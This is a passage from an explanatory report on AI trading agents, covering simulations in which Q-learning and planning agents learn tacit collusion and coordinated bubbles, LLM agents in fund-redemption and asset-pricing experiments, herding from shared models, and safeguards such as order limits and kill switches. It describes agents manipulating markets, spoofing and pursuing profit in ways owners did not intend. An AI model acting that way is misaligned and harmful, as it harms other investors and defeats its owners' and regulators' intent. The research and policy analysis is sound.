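where y is the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, z is the investors' order, and θ is the weight on accurate pricing. The first term grows with the position that the market maker has to take on, and the second grows with the pricing error.

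The speculators never see one another's orders. Dou and colleagues deliberately limited the speculators' information about the past to the previous period's asset values and prices. All the speculators use the same Q-learning algorithm with the same settings.

A simpler example shows why these speculators would benefit from colluding. Suppose a share trades at $50, two speculators know it is worth $51.20, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 10 cents. For now, suppose also that there is no noise and that both pay the final price. If each maximises its own immediate profit, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises to $50.80 and each makes $1,600. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises to $50.60 and each makes $1,800. But if one buys 4,500 while the other sticks to 3,000, the first makes $2,025 and the second only $1,350.

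Economists can place the agents' actual profits on a scale between these two outcomes:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the speculators earn as much as a cartel that makes its decisions jointly. In the example, an average profit of $1,700 would score 0.5.

According to Goldstein, the simulated agents, which had no way to communicate, earned more than the competitive profit when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. They sustained collusion through one mechanism when noise was low and a different one when it was high.

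### Price triggers when noise is low

When noise is low, a speculator can tell from the price that a rival has traded too aggressively. In the example, the price should reach $50.60 if both speculators restrain themselves, but it reaches $50.75 if one buys 4,500 shares. Suppose the other speculator responds to any price above $50.70 by buying 4,000 shares in each of the next two periods. The cheat gains $225 once but loses $200 in each of those periods if both compete, so it ends up worse off unless it heavily discounts later profits.

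This is a price-trigger strategy, which economists first described for human cartels whose members can't observe one another's output. Dou and colleagues found that their agents learned something very similar. After large unexpected price moves, the agents traded aggressively and everyone's profits fell. Each agent could learn this from its own table alone, because trading gently right after such a move had earned low profits in the past. It did not need to identify the cheat or recognize that a rival was punishing anyone, so the strategy doesn't require an opponent model.

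More noise makes cheating harder to detect. If random orders typically move the price by 2 cents, an unexplained rise of 15 cents stands out. If they typically move it by 30 cents, the speculators cannot tell whether the same rise came from cheating or chance, and they would often punish each other when no one had cheated.

Dou and colleagues also prove that, in their model, this kind of collusion is impossible when noise is high or when prices already follow the asset's value closely, even if the speculators are fully rational. To collude, speculators must be able to monitor one another through the price, but their own trades must not push it so close to the asset's true value that no profit is left to share.

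### A learning bias when noise is high

The agents also earned more than the competitive profit in very noisy markets, where price triggers cannot work. The way they learned from bad luck made them too cautious.

Suppose an agent's table values buying 4,500 shares at $2,025 and buying 3,000 at $1,800. These are the correct averages in the example as long as the other speculator buys 3,000. Ignore later periods, and let α be 0.1. The agent buys 4,500 shares, but noise traders happen to push the price up by another 67 cents, so it loses $990. The entry for buying 4,500 falls to

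0.9 × $2,025 + 0.1 × (−$990) = $1,723.50

The agent now rates buying 3,000 shares above buying 4,500, so it stops buying 4,500. The entry for that action then stays too low unless a random experiment corrects it. Good luck doesn't have the same lasting effect, because if the entry is too high, the agent keeps buying 4,500 and later results bring the entry back down.

Noise affects aggressive trades most, since each cent of it applies to 4,500 shares instead of 3,000. The agents therefore tend to abandon these trades, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. If every agent does so, they all trade less aggressively and earn more. The researchers call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call collusion through price triggers "artificial intelligence".

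The bias depends on α, which Dou and colleagues call the forgetting rate. An entry's ten most recent outcomes carry 65% of the weight when α is 0.1 and just under 10% when it is 0.01. At the lower rate, one bad result lowers the entry much less, but learning takes longer.

The simulations also show that the two mechanisms respond differently to market conditions.

| | Price triggers | Learning bias |
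|---|---|---|
| Reason for trading gently | Aggressive trading leads to lower profits later | Bad luck made aggressive trading look unprofitable |
| Effect of less noise | More collusion | Less collusion |
| Effect of valuing later profits more | More collusion | Little change |
| Main source of the extra profit | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
| Most important settings | The balance between experimenting and learning speed | The forgetting rate |

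Over-pruning has the effect of collusion, but no threat of punishment sustains it, and an agent that traded more aggressively would often earn more. A firm that noticed this would have a good reason to improve its algorithm. Dou and colleagues respond with another experiment, in which agents also learned how sophisticated an algorithm to use. The agents often settled on less advanced algorithms, even though any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone. At a real firm, however, people usually choose the algorithm, and they can compare versions without waiting for the agent to learn which is better.

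### Effects on other traders

With either mechanism, liquidity falls and prices become less accurate. In the share example, information worth $1.20 moves the price by 80 cents when speculators compete but only 60 cents when they collude, so the price reflects half of what they know instead of two-thirds. People who use share prices to decide where to invest would have worse information, even if they never traded with the speculators.

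Unlike a flash crash, this kind of harm involves no price collapse or sudden loss. Dou and colleagues describe the study as a qualitative proof of concept, so they don't estimate how much collusion would cost investors in a real market.

The same restraint could partly help large investors, because programs that trade less aggressively on their information might push the price less when they detect a pension fund's order. But the speculators in these simulations are given the asset's value from the start and don't have to detect anyone's orders, so the simulations don't test whether order anticipation would cost large investors less.

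### Planning agents and bubbles

In the first set of simulations, agents trade a new asset each period, so they can't build up a position and sell it later. Dou, Goldstein and Ji removed this limit in a second paper. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few informed speculators, positive-feedback investors, and arbitrageurs who can correct only some of the mispricing. The speculators use reinforcement learning with an explicit planning module.

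When feedback trading is strong, these speculators learn to create bubbles. They buy together and push the price above the asset's true value. The positive-feedback investors buy because the price has risen, which raises it further, and the speculators then sell together. The same strategy works in reverse, with the speculators first pushing the price too low.

Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $102, and every 1,000 shares bought or sold move the price by $1. Two speculators buy 2,000 shares each. Feedback investors then buy 500 shares for every dollar the price has risen. This table shows the price if the feedback investors do not sell when it falls.

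| Step | Shares | Price afterwards | Average price of these trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy | 4,000 | $104 | $102 |
| Feedback investors buy | 2,000 | $106 | $105 |
| Speculators sell | 4,000 | $102 | $104 |

Each speculator makes $4,000. The feedback investors lose $6,000 because they paid an average of $105 for shares worth $102. The traders who took the other side of everyone's orders lose the remaining $2,000. If the feedback investors also sold as the price fell, they could push it below $102, and the bubble would end in a crash.

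As in predatory trading, all the profit comes from other people's price impact, here the $2 that the feedback investors added. A predatory trader waits for someone who already has to trade, but these speculators cause the orders they exploit.

The speculators also make more money by working together. If only one speculator bought 2,000 shares, the price would rise by $2 and the feedback investors would buy only 1,000 shares. The speculator would make $2,000, half of what each makes when both take part. Their profits depend even more on how strongly feedback investors respond to price changes. If feedback investors bought 100 shares per dollar of price increase instead of 500, each of the two speculators would make only $800.

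### Why coordinated bubbles are hard to sustain

Dou identifies two obstacles to this kind of coordination. One is time inconsistency, which means that a plan may be attractive at the start but not worth following once the bubble is large. In the example, both speculators plan to wait until the price reaches $106 and then sell at an average of $104. But if one sells its 2,000 shares first, when the price is $105.90, it gets an average of $104.90 and makes $5,800 instead of $4,000, while the other gets a worse price.

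Each speculator can predict this, so each wants to sell slightly before the other. If both reason this way, their sales move earlier and earlier, until they sell at $104, before any feedback investor has bought. They then receive an average of $102, which is what they paid. A speculator that expects this has no reason to help create the bubble.

The other obstacle is that punishment is weak when no large bubble forms, because the threat of bursting a bubble works only against a trader who has a lot invested in it. Suppose one speculator buys only 500 shares in case it is the last to sell, and the price rises by just $2.50. The other could punish it by selling early and pushing the price down. But each dollar of that fall would cost the cautious speculator only $500, while the punisher still holds up to 2,000 shares and could lose four times as much.

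The planning agents overcome both obstacles with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein explains that these partly resemble the simpler price triggers, but that sustaining a bubble takes more than a simple trigger. One way to picture such a rule is as several linked conditions:

1. Buy 2,000 shares, and continue only if the price rises to about $104.
2. Hold the shares until the price reaches $106, but sell immediately if it drops before then.
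3. If either condition fails, don't join the next bubble.

The agents' actual rules may differ, but this version shows how linked triggers can help. The first condition lets each speculator tell whether the other has joined in, even though neither can see the other's orders. The second limits the loss from waiting while a rival sells. Under the third, selling early gains $1,800 now but costs $4,000 in the next round, so missing a single bubble is enough punishment if the agent values a dollar in the next round at more than 45 cents now. The third condition also punishes a speculator for staying out, even when there is no bubble to burst.

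In the simulations, the agents found such rules without communicating. Goldstein compares the resulting price path with two baselines, non-collusive trading and reactive Q-learning. Only the planning agents amplified a rise in the asset's value into a coordinated bubble, after which the price returned to that value. This suggests that the bubble required planning as well as learning in this market.

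Of the simulated agents described here, these come closest to modeling other participants and choosing sequences of trades to profit from them. An agent that predicts how the price will move after a rise is in effect predicting the feedback investors' orders. It could choose the same trades without representing those investors, by learning only that prices tend to keep rising after a large increase.

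The evidence for coordinated bubbles is weaker than that for simple collusion. By July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had invited Dou and colleagues to revise the first paper, but Georgia State University described the second as a preliminary draft when Dou presented it there. The second paper's simulated market also contained the kinds of traders that make bubbles profitable. However, the genetic algorithm learned to raise prices in a different market where other traders followed recent returns. LLM agents also knowingly bought into overpriced markets in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), although joining a bubble requires much less coordination than creating one.

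### Whether the results carry over to real markets

People sometimes behave differently in experiments than in ordinary life. Goldstein argues that AI agents are unlikely to do this, because they cannot tell a simulation from a real market. He concludes that the results are quite credible evidence about real markets.

His premise is right for a Q-learning agent, which always chooses the same action given the same table and state. It may not hold for an LLM agent that can read about its surroundings. But his conclusion doesn't follow even for Q-learning, because the table depends on the market in which the agent trained. Researchers therefore also have to show that the simulated market resembles a real one. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that trading algorithms in use may not rely only on Q-learning.

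Training time is one difference. A table with 300 states and 15 actions has 4,500 entries. Updating each entry 100 times takes 450,000 trades if the agent visits them all equally often, and more if it doesn't. That would take almost 1,800 years at one trade a day, but about 19 trading days at one trade a second during US trading hours. Training time is therefore a strong objection for agents that hold positions for days and a fairly weak one for high-frequency traders.

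Even a fast agent would lose money while it experimented, so firms have good reason to train it outside the real market first. An agent trained on historical prices could not learn to collude or manipulate, because those prices would not respond to its trades. An agent trained in a simulator full of copies of itself could learn strategies that depend on those copies. On the real market, it would meet rivals with different tables, which might not treat the same price as a sign of cheating.

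Dou and colleagues use the same algorithm for every agent in their simulations. They say this helps both kinds of collusion but isn't strictly necessary, and that real firms may end up with similar systems because they build on the same underlying models. Work on product pricing, rather than trading, suggests that two agents that might each collude with a copy of themselves do not always collude with each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a Q-learning seller paired with an LLM seller never settled at a stable price above the competitive level.

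Real markets also change in ways the simulated one doesn't. In the first paper, the average value of the assets, the amount of noise and the number of speculators stay the same throughout a run. Real volatility shifts from hour to hour, firms update their programs, and new competitors arrive. Suppose a third speculator enters the earlier share example while the first two still buy 3,000 shares each. Its best choice is to buy 3,000 as well. The price then rises by 90 cents, and each speculator makes $900, half of what the first two were making. Three competing speculators would earn the same amount, so the collusive profit has disappeared.

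The number of traders matters even without new entrants. The next table extends the share example to larger groups of traders, keeping the value and price impact the same.

| Number of speculators | Profit each if all compete | Profit each if all collude | Profit of one that cheats while the rest collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,600 | $1,800 | $2,025 |
| 5 | $400 | $720 | $1,296 |
| 10 | $119 | $360 | $1,089 |

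Cheating on a collusive arrangement raises a trader's profit by an eighth when there are two speculators and triples it when there are ten. Larger groups also gain more from colluding, but the gain from cheating grows faster. In Dou and colleagues' theory, price-trigger collusion likewise weakens as the number of speculators rises.

A real exchange has thousands of traders, but far fewer may compete for the same opportunity. In the E-mini and Swedish records, groups of no more than 16 high-frequency traders took part in about a third of trades. Assuming a few large agents is therefore more realistic for some fast strategies than it might seem. It would be much less realistic for ordinary investing, where many funds study the same companies.

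Other traders may also adapt. The noise traders and information-insensitive investors in the simulations never learn that they are losing money. In the bubble example, feedback investors overpay each time and still buy into the next bubble. Real investors might stop, though new ones could replace them. More sophisticated traders might exploit the learning agents. *Trading against Algorithms* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2025) analyses a market where rational investors trade with a Q-learning agent. The agent's demand depends on its past returns and affects prices, which makes future returns partly predictable. A rival that understood this could bet on the agent's next move.

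These objections weaken some findings more than others. Learned spoofing seems the most likely to carry over to real markets, because a single agent can discover it and people have already profited from it. Price-trigger collusion could plausibly arise among a few fast firms in a calm market. A coordinated bubble requires more conditions to hold at once, including planning agents with compatible strategies, many feedback investors and too little arbitrage to stop the price from overshooting. Over-pruning may persist where nobody notices it, but any firm that does notice could profit by correcting it.

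There is little direct evidence of AI collusion in real financial markets. Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023) reported that nobody had yet found any. Dou and colleagues note that Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until 2025, said that high-frequency trading machines were already showing cooperative behaviour without human input, but his remark is not a measurement. They also cite a study by Assad and others that links pricing algorithms to higher prices in a product market. Researchers can't easily repeat such a study for trading, because they don't know which firms use which algorithms.

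Ethereum's arbitrage bots are partly comparable. Daian and colleagues suspected that the bots once held down their bids. If they did, nobody showed that they had learned to do so by themselves, and they probably stopped when competition grew stronger.

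## How more capable agents could make the damage worse

Most of the learning agents in those simulations were simple, and the programs behind most documented crashes were even simpler. More capable agents could do more damage by predicting other traders better, planning further ahead, or acting alike because they share a model. They could also pursue profit in ways their owners or lawmakers never intended, or become cheap enough for anyone to run. But some of the same abilities could make markets calmer, and in one detailed experiment the simpler agents caused worse panics.

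### Better prediction of other traders

Better evidence would let a program detect hidden orders much sooner. In the Swedish data, a program that only counted sales would need about 5,500 trades to reach even odds that a typical large seller was present, and by then the order would be finished. The number of trades needed falls with the square of the signal's strength. If a better program combined timing, order sizes and standing orders into a signal twice as strong, it would need only about 1,400 trades. About three-quarters of the order would then remain, and the seller would probably get a worse price for it.

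A better estimate of why others are selling can also lead a trader to buy in a crash. Suppose heavy selling has pushed a share from $50 to $49. The share is worth $50 if the seller only needs cash and $48 if the seller has bad news. A market maker that thinks these equally likely expects no profit from buying at $49, so it doesn't buy. If its opponent model lowers the estimated chance of bad news to 20%, it expects to make 60 cents a share, so it buys and slows the fall.

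Such a program can help the seller or prey on it, depending partly on how much traders can still afford to buy, as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model. Better prediction may improve liquidity least in a market-wide crash, when high-frequency traders have tended to take liquidity instead of supplying it.

### The fund-redemption game

Prediction is harder when everyone's best choice depends on everyone else's. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies this problem using a simulated mutual fund with 50 investors. Twenty always stay in the fund, and the other 30 are AI agents that choose whether to redeem their shares now or stay.

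An agent that redeems receives 1. The fund's assets are hard to sell quickly, so it must sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out. An agent that stays receives

[(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)] × 2θ

where W is the number of agents that redeem, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments do. The first part of the formula is the fraction of each remaining share's assets that survives the redemptions. These are the payoffs when θ is 0.6.

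| Other agents that redeem | Payoff from staying | Payoff from redeeming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

If θ is below 0.5, redeeming is always better, and if θ is above about 0.76, staying is always better. In between, an agent should do whatever most of the others do. If all the agents redeem when θ is 0.6, each gets 1 instead of 1.20, only because each fears the others will redeem. The same logic applies to bank runs and attacks on currencies.

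Anand and colleagues first used Q-learning agents, which played the game 500,000 times. These agents saw θ and their own payoffs but not the formula. The researchers then used LLM agents based on DeepSeek's R1. These agents read the rules, including the formula, and chose once. Each received the same prompt in a separate session.

Both kinds chose correctly when θ was very low or very high. In the middle range, the Q-learners all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. An investor would switch at the same point if every other investor decided by tossing a coin. The Q-learners did not model their opponents, but they learned while the others were experimenting at random, which may explain the match.

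In the middle range, some LLM agents redeemed and others stayed. Anand and colleagues used another LLM to sort the agents' written reasoning. Some agents stayed because they expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they expected caution, treated both choices as equally likely or looked only at the worst case. The agents explicitly modelled their opponents but made different predictions, even though every opponent was a copy of the same LLM.

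The researchers then added the risk of default. The fund now earned its full return with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to the agents that stayed. The average payoff was the same as before, so an agent that considered only the average payoff should not have changed its behaviour, and the LLM agents barely changed theirs. They also calculated almost exactly how many redemptions would make staying unprofitable. When θ was 0.55, for example, their average answer was 13.6 and the correct answer was 13.3.

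The Q-learners, by contrast, came to redeem at almost every value of θ, even where staying was better regardless of what the others did. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose θ is 0.8, nobody redeems, and an agent has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.60 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default lowers its estimate by a tenth, so five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94. The agent then redeems, because redeeming always pays 1.

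Five defaults in a row happen only about once in 3,000 attempts, but the agent encounters the same state thousands of times. Once it redeems, only a random experiment can correct the entry, and these experiments become rarer over time. Each redemption also makes staying less profitable for the others. A similar bias causes over-pruning in Dou and colleagues' simulations, but it raised the agents' profits there and lowers them here.

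In this experiment, the agents that could reason were less prone to panic but harder to predict. The fund's underlying weakness remained, since their needless redemptions still increased as its assets became more expensive to sell. The comparison also favours the LLM agents, because they knew the exact payoffs and the number of investors, which real investors don't. In practice, a firm might also notice that its Q-learner was losing money and correct it. The LLM results come from a single model, whose written reasoning may not fully explain its choices.

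### Longer plans across several markets

If a program predicts how other market participants will respond to each trade with 90% accuracy, a five-trade plan works 59% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the same plan would work 95% of the time. The longest plan with at least an even chance of success would grow from six trades to 68, so a fairly small gain in accuracy could make much longer plans practical.

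General AI systems are getting better at long tasks. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, noted in the speech *Agents of change* that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. This is weak evidence about trading, because other traders can change their behaviour to profit from an agent's next move, and software usually doesn't.

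A plan that covers several markets is also harder to detect. The trader may lose money in one market to make more in another, so the supervisor of each market sees only part of the plan. To manipulate an index, for example, a trader has to move the prices of the securities in it, and the profit usually comes from other contracts tied to the index. Anand and colleagues mention the case of Jane Street, a trading firm that India's securities regulator barred from the country's markets over alleged index manipulation. That case is about a firm's conduct, though, and isn't evidence that an agent came up with such a plan by itself.

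The planning agents that created bubbles are the best evidence that longer plans can be more harmful, but those agents needed compatible partners and investors who reliably followed the price. A plan that uses more markets also incurs more fees and involves more traders who may respond in unexpected ways.

Planning can also prevent damage. On 6 May 2010, an execution algorithm sold 75,000 E-mini contracts at a pace based only on trading volume. If it had also predicted its own effect on the price, it would probably have sold more slowly, because selling as the price collapsed cost its owner money.

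### Many agents built on the same few models

Suppose each of 100 funds has a one-in-ten chance of selling after a certain kind of news. If they decide independently, about ten usually sell, and the chance that more than 20 sell is below one in 1,000. If they all follow one model with the same one-in-ten chance of selling, all 100 sell one time in ten, and none sells the rest of the time. Each fund sells equally often in both cases, so tests of a single fund would not reveal the difference.

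Agents running the same model can still make different decisions, as Anand and colleagues' identical LLM agents did. They were easier to predict in another version of the game, in which no agent saw θ and each received a private estimate of it that could be wrong by up to 0.05. Each agent then redeemed if its estimate was below a cut-off, and expected the others to do the same. When θ was 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

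Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* that private information of this kind could help LLM agents coordinate. Q-learners that received imprecise estimates redeemed more than theory predicts, but as long as the fund could not default, they often settled on partial redemptions instead of a full run. If real agents all read the same news feed, their information would vary less, so shared data could matter as much as shared models.

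*Dissecting AI Trading*, by Shumiao Ouyang and Pengfei Sui, compares markets in which all the traders use the same model. In each market, 20 LLM agents started with 100 units of cash and four shares each, and traded for 20 rounds. Each round, a share paid either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, which the agents knew, and cash earned 5% interest. The average payment was 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout. A rational agent would pay more than 14 only if it expected to resell the share at a higher price.

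Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models and measured the average squared gap between the price and 14. In the table, the square root of that figure gives a rough idea of the typical error.

| Model used by all 20 agents | Average squared gap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 7.0 |
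| GPT-4o mini | 106.0 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 10.7 |

The average price across all the models rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back. The agents forecast that recent price rises would continue. When the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, their forecast for the next ten rounds was about 6 points higher. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. During bubbles, some agents wrote that they were chasing momentum or riding the bubble. An agent that rides a bubble expects someone else to pay more later, so it has at least a crude model of other traders.

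Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite priced the share much more accurately than the older models from the same families, so these results don't suggest that newer models are worse. But these are only two comparisons, and all seven models in the table are now several generations old. If most traders relied on a single model, the market's stability would depend heavily on which one. For example, a market of DeepSeek V3 agents would have been calm, unlike a market of Llama 3.1 agents.

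Using a variety of models may reduce herding. Ouyang and Sui tested this in markets with 12 agents from each of two models. Mixing DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o mini produced much less mispricing than GPT-4o mini alone, but some other mixtures were about as bad as the worse of their two models. The agents couldn't borrow money or sell shares they didn't own. In a real market, short sellers could do more to correct an overpriced share, while borrowers could push its price higher.

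Researchers also disagree about how closely such agents resemble people. Ouyang and Sui found that the agents showed many of the patterns seen in human experiments, but *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Studies that use LLM agents to predict how people would trade therefore warrant more caution than studies of the agents themselves.

Similar agents may also collude more easily. Dou and Goldstein's Wharton paper, *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, reports that algorithms are more able to collude when they become more alike and fewer firms control the AI technology or the data. Gong's *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) argues more generally that the effect on the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are, how closely they are linked and how firms govern them. Gong's argument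 is consistent with the experiments, but the model behind it is conceptual, and the paper's exploratory study of share prices doesn't validate it.

Human traders could also provide some variety. Goldstein expects people to remain in the market because they may have information that algorithms lack. He and his colleagues are studying how human traders and algorithms interact.

Central banks have begun running their own tests for herding. *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will place LLM agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to find out how the agents interpret information and respond to limits, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June 2026 and had not published results.

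### Goals that the owner or the law did not intend

An instruction to maximise profit does not rule out market manipulation. Suppose spoofing would earn an agent $1,000 a day, with a one-in-10,000 chance each day of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500 a day, so an agent that treats fines as an ordinary cost will spoof. If it trains in a simulator without a regulator, it will not take the fine into account.

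In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed how firms' AI models could threaten financial stability. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024), he distinguished between a model that fails and a model given the wrong goal. An image classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon has the right goal but fails to achieve it. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips pursues that goal perfectly and destroys everything else of value in the process.

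The trading experiments mostly support the worry about choosing the wrong goal. Byrd's spoofing agent and the theorem prover that reconstructed the bZx attack both had goals that measured only the money gained.

Breeden also raises the possibility that agents' objectives could drift from the original ones. There is much less evidence for this in trading. Byrd's agent and the theorem prover kept the same goal throughout, and only the methods they found were unwelcome. Greater capability makes a badly chosen goal more dangerous even without drift, because it gives the agent more ways to pursue that goal.

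However, an owner may find it easier to correct an agent that understands written instructions. When Ouyang and Sui added prompts that discouraged particular biases, bubbles became significantly smaller. Prompts that encouraged the same biases made bubbles larger, so a careless or dishonest owner could make them worse. A prompt also can't address behaviour that its writer hasn't thought of.

Agents with correct goals could still do damage. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Financial Policy Committee's view that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one did what its owner intended. The same was true of many simple programs in the crash of 2010.

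### Agents run by amateurs

A single amateur's agent, like the one the hydrologist built, can hardly affect a large market. But if 410,000 people each gave an agent $10,000, the agents would together control $4.1 billion, about the size of the sell order in the 2010 crash. If they reacted to the same news in the same way, they could make a fall in prices much worse.

In a speech on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that agents acting for ordinary customers could accelerate bank runs, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. A customer may wait until morning to move money, or never hear the rumour that starts a run. An agent that watches the news all night could find the rumour and move the money immediately. Barr also said banks might be unable to confirm that a customer had authorised an agent.

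Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee found unresolved questions about who is liable when an automated transaction goes wrong, and that some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts. According to Legal 500, the head of the FCA told Parliament that tools that give general information instead of a personal recommendation fall entirely outside UK financial regulation. Someone could connect such a tool to a brokerage account and let it trade.

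Still, there is no confirmed case of amateurs' agents causing a crash. Many of these agents would probably lose money, and their owners would then switch them off. Agents given different instructions and information may also trade against one another. The risk seems greatest if one popular product supplies the model, the prompt and the data to most of its users. Anand and colleagues suggest that financial institutions may need to know whether and how their customers use AI tools, since a fund that doesn't know this can't easily estimate how many investors might leave at once.

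### What officials have observed and what they fear

Official warnings about trading agents mostly describe what could happen. In February 2025, Barr said that agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation and so fuel bubbles and crashes (Treasury & Risk, *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets*, 2025). That October, Jonathan Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*), though he named herding as a possible future risk.

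According to Breeden's later summary, the Financial Policy Committee judged in April 2026 that companies were rapidly taking on more debt to build AI infrastructure, so a fall in the price of AI-related assets could do more harm to the financial system. That judgement didn't concern trading agents, but the same month the Bank told Parliament that it was running simulations to see whether AI agents would herd. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

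On 30 June, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She cited FMSB's review, so her statement doesn't independently confirm the industry's own account. She feared that agents might respond in the same way to the same triggers and amplify volatility in markets already under stress. She added that firms' use of agents could change quickly, and raised the idea of market-wide kill switches.

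Hall sounded more worried by November. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall said autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The first two fears match what Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in simulations, but the warning was again about possible damage.

In his speech on 16 November, Barr warned that reliance on AI models could lead to herding and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. CNA reports these remarks alongside a Federal Reserve survey in which 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence of concern about trading agents, because the worries CNA lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint.

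In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee found that the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, Business Quarter reports. In the survey by the Bank and the FCA, besides the 2% of full respondents with broadly autonomous agents, 46% had agents that could take actions within set limits, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so the share of firms that let agents trade could be much lower.

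None of these statements, as reported, identifies a market loss caused by an AI agent. Gong also expects agents to work mainly under human supervision and within limits in the near term. That would reduce the risk of a single agent trading out of control, but herding could still happen. If many fund managers ask similar models whether to sell and follow the answer, they can all sell at once even if a person approves every order.

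## Which safeguards work against which failures

Requiring a person to approve every order can catch a mistyped one, but it does little against herding. Other safeguards also interrupt a failure at one particular step and have little effect on harm that arises elsewhere.

| Safeguard | What it interrupts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the size and price of orders | A mistaken order, before it reaches an exchange | Law in the US, EU and UK |
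| Testing before use | A faulty program, before it starts trading | Law in the EU and UK |
| Kill switch at one firm | A faulty program that is already trading | Law in the EU and UK |
| Single-stock price limits | Trades far from a share's recent price | Binding in the US |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A fall across the whole market | Binding in the US |
| Frequent batch auctions | Races to trade against outdated quotes | Proposed as a replacement for continuous trading |
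| Market-wide kill switch for AI trading | Selling by many faulty agents at once | An idea the Bank of England is exploring |

### Stopping a faulty program

In the US, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The New York Stock Exchange's *Strengthening U.S. equity* credits this "Market Access Rule" with new risk controls and price checks at brokers. EU firms have similar duties under MiFID II, the main EU law on financial markets, and RTS 6, its detailed rules for algorithmic trading. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how supervisors should apply these rules.

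RTS 6 requires limits on each order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages a firm sends, and on how often a strategy can repeat itself automatically. ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn the trader, from hard blocks, which the trader can't override alone. In 2022, a Citigroup trader who had mistyped an order dismissed hundreds of warnings but couldn't dismiss the hard blocks that stopped $248 billion of it. After the crash that followed, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls. They found that most firms had controls, but that practices differed and were not always robust.

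Controls also have to add up small orders. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares, and a router sends orders for 100 at a time. A limit of 500 shares per order would let every order through, even if the router never stopped. A limit of 1,000 shares on the running total would stop the router after the tenth order. ESMA expects firms to check the original order, the pieces and their total. Such a check would probably have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss, since its router no longer counted the shares it had already traded.

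These limits work regardless of why the program went wrong, so they are useful for AI agents too. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* describes a bot called Lobstar Wilde, whose owner had instructed it to "make no mistakes". Despite this instruction, within three days of going live it tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip but sent everything it held, about $250,000 by its own account. A cap on the size of each payment would have prevented this.

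Order limits are much less effective against a crash made up of orders that firms meant to send. Waddell & Reed meant to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts on 6 May 2010, and its algorithm sold them in small orders. A firm's controls also have no data on other firms' orders, so they can't detect that many programs are about to sell at the same time.

EU firms must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. They must also show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should prompt a new test, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. An agent that updates its table once a second would make 23,400 changes in a US trading day. A firm can avoid trading on untested changes by switching off learning while the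 agent trades, then testing each retrained version before it goes live.

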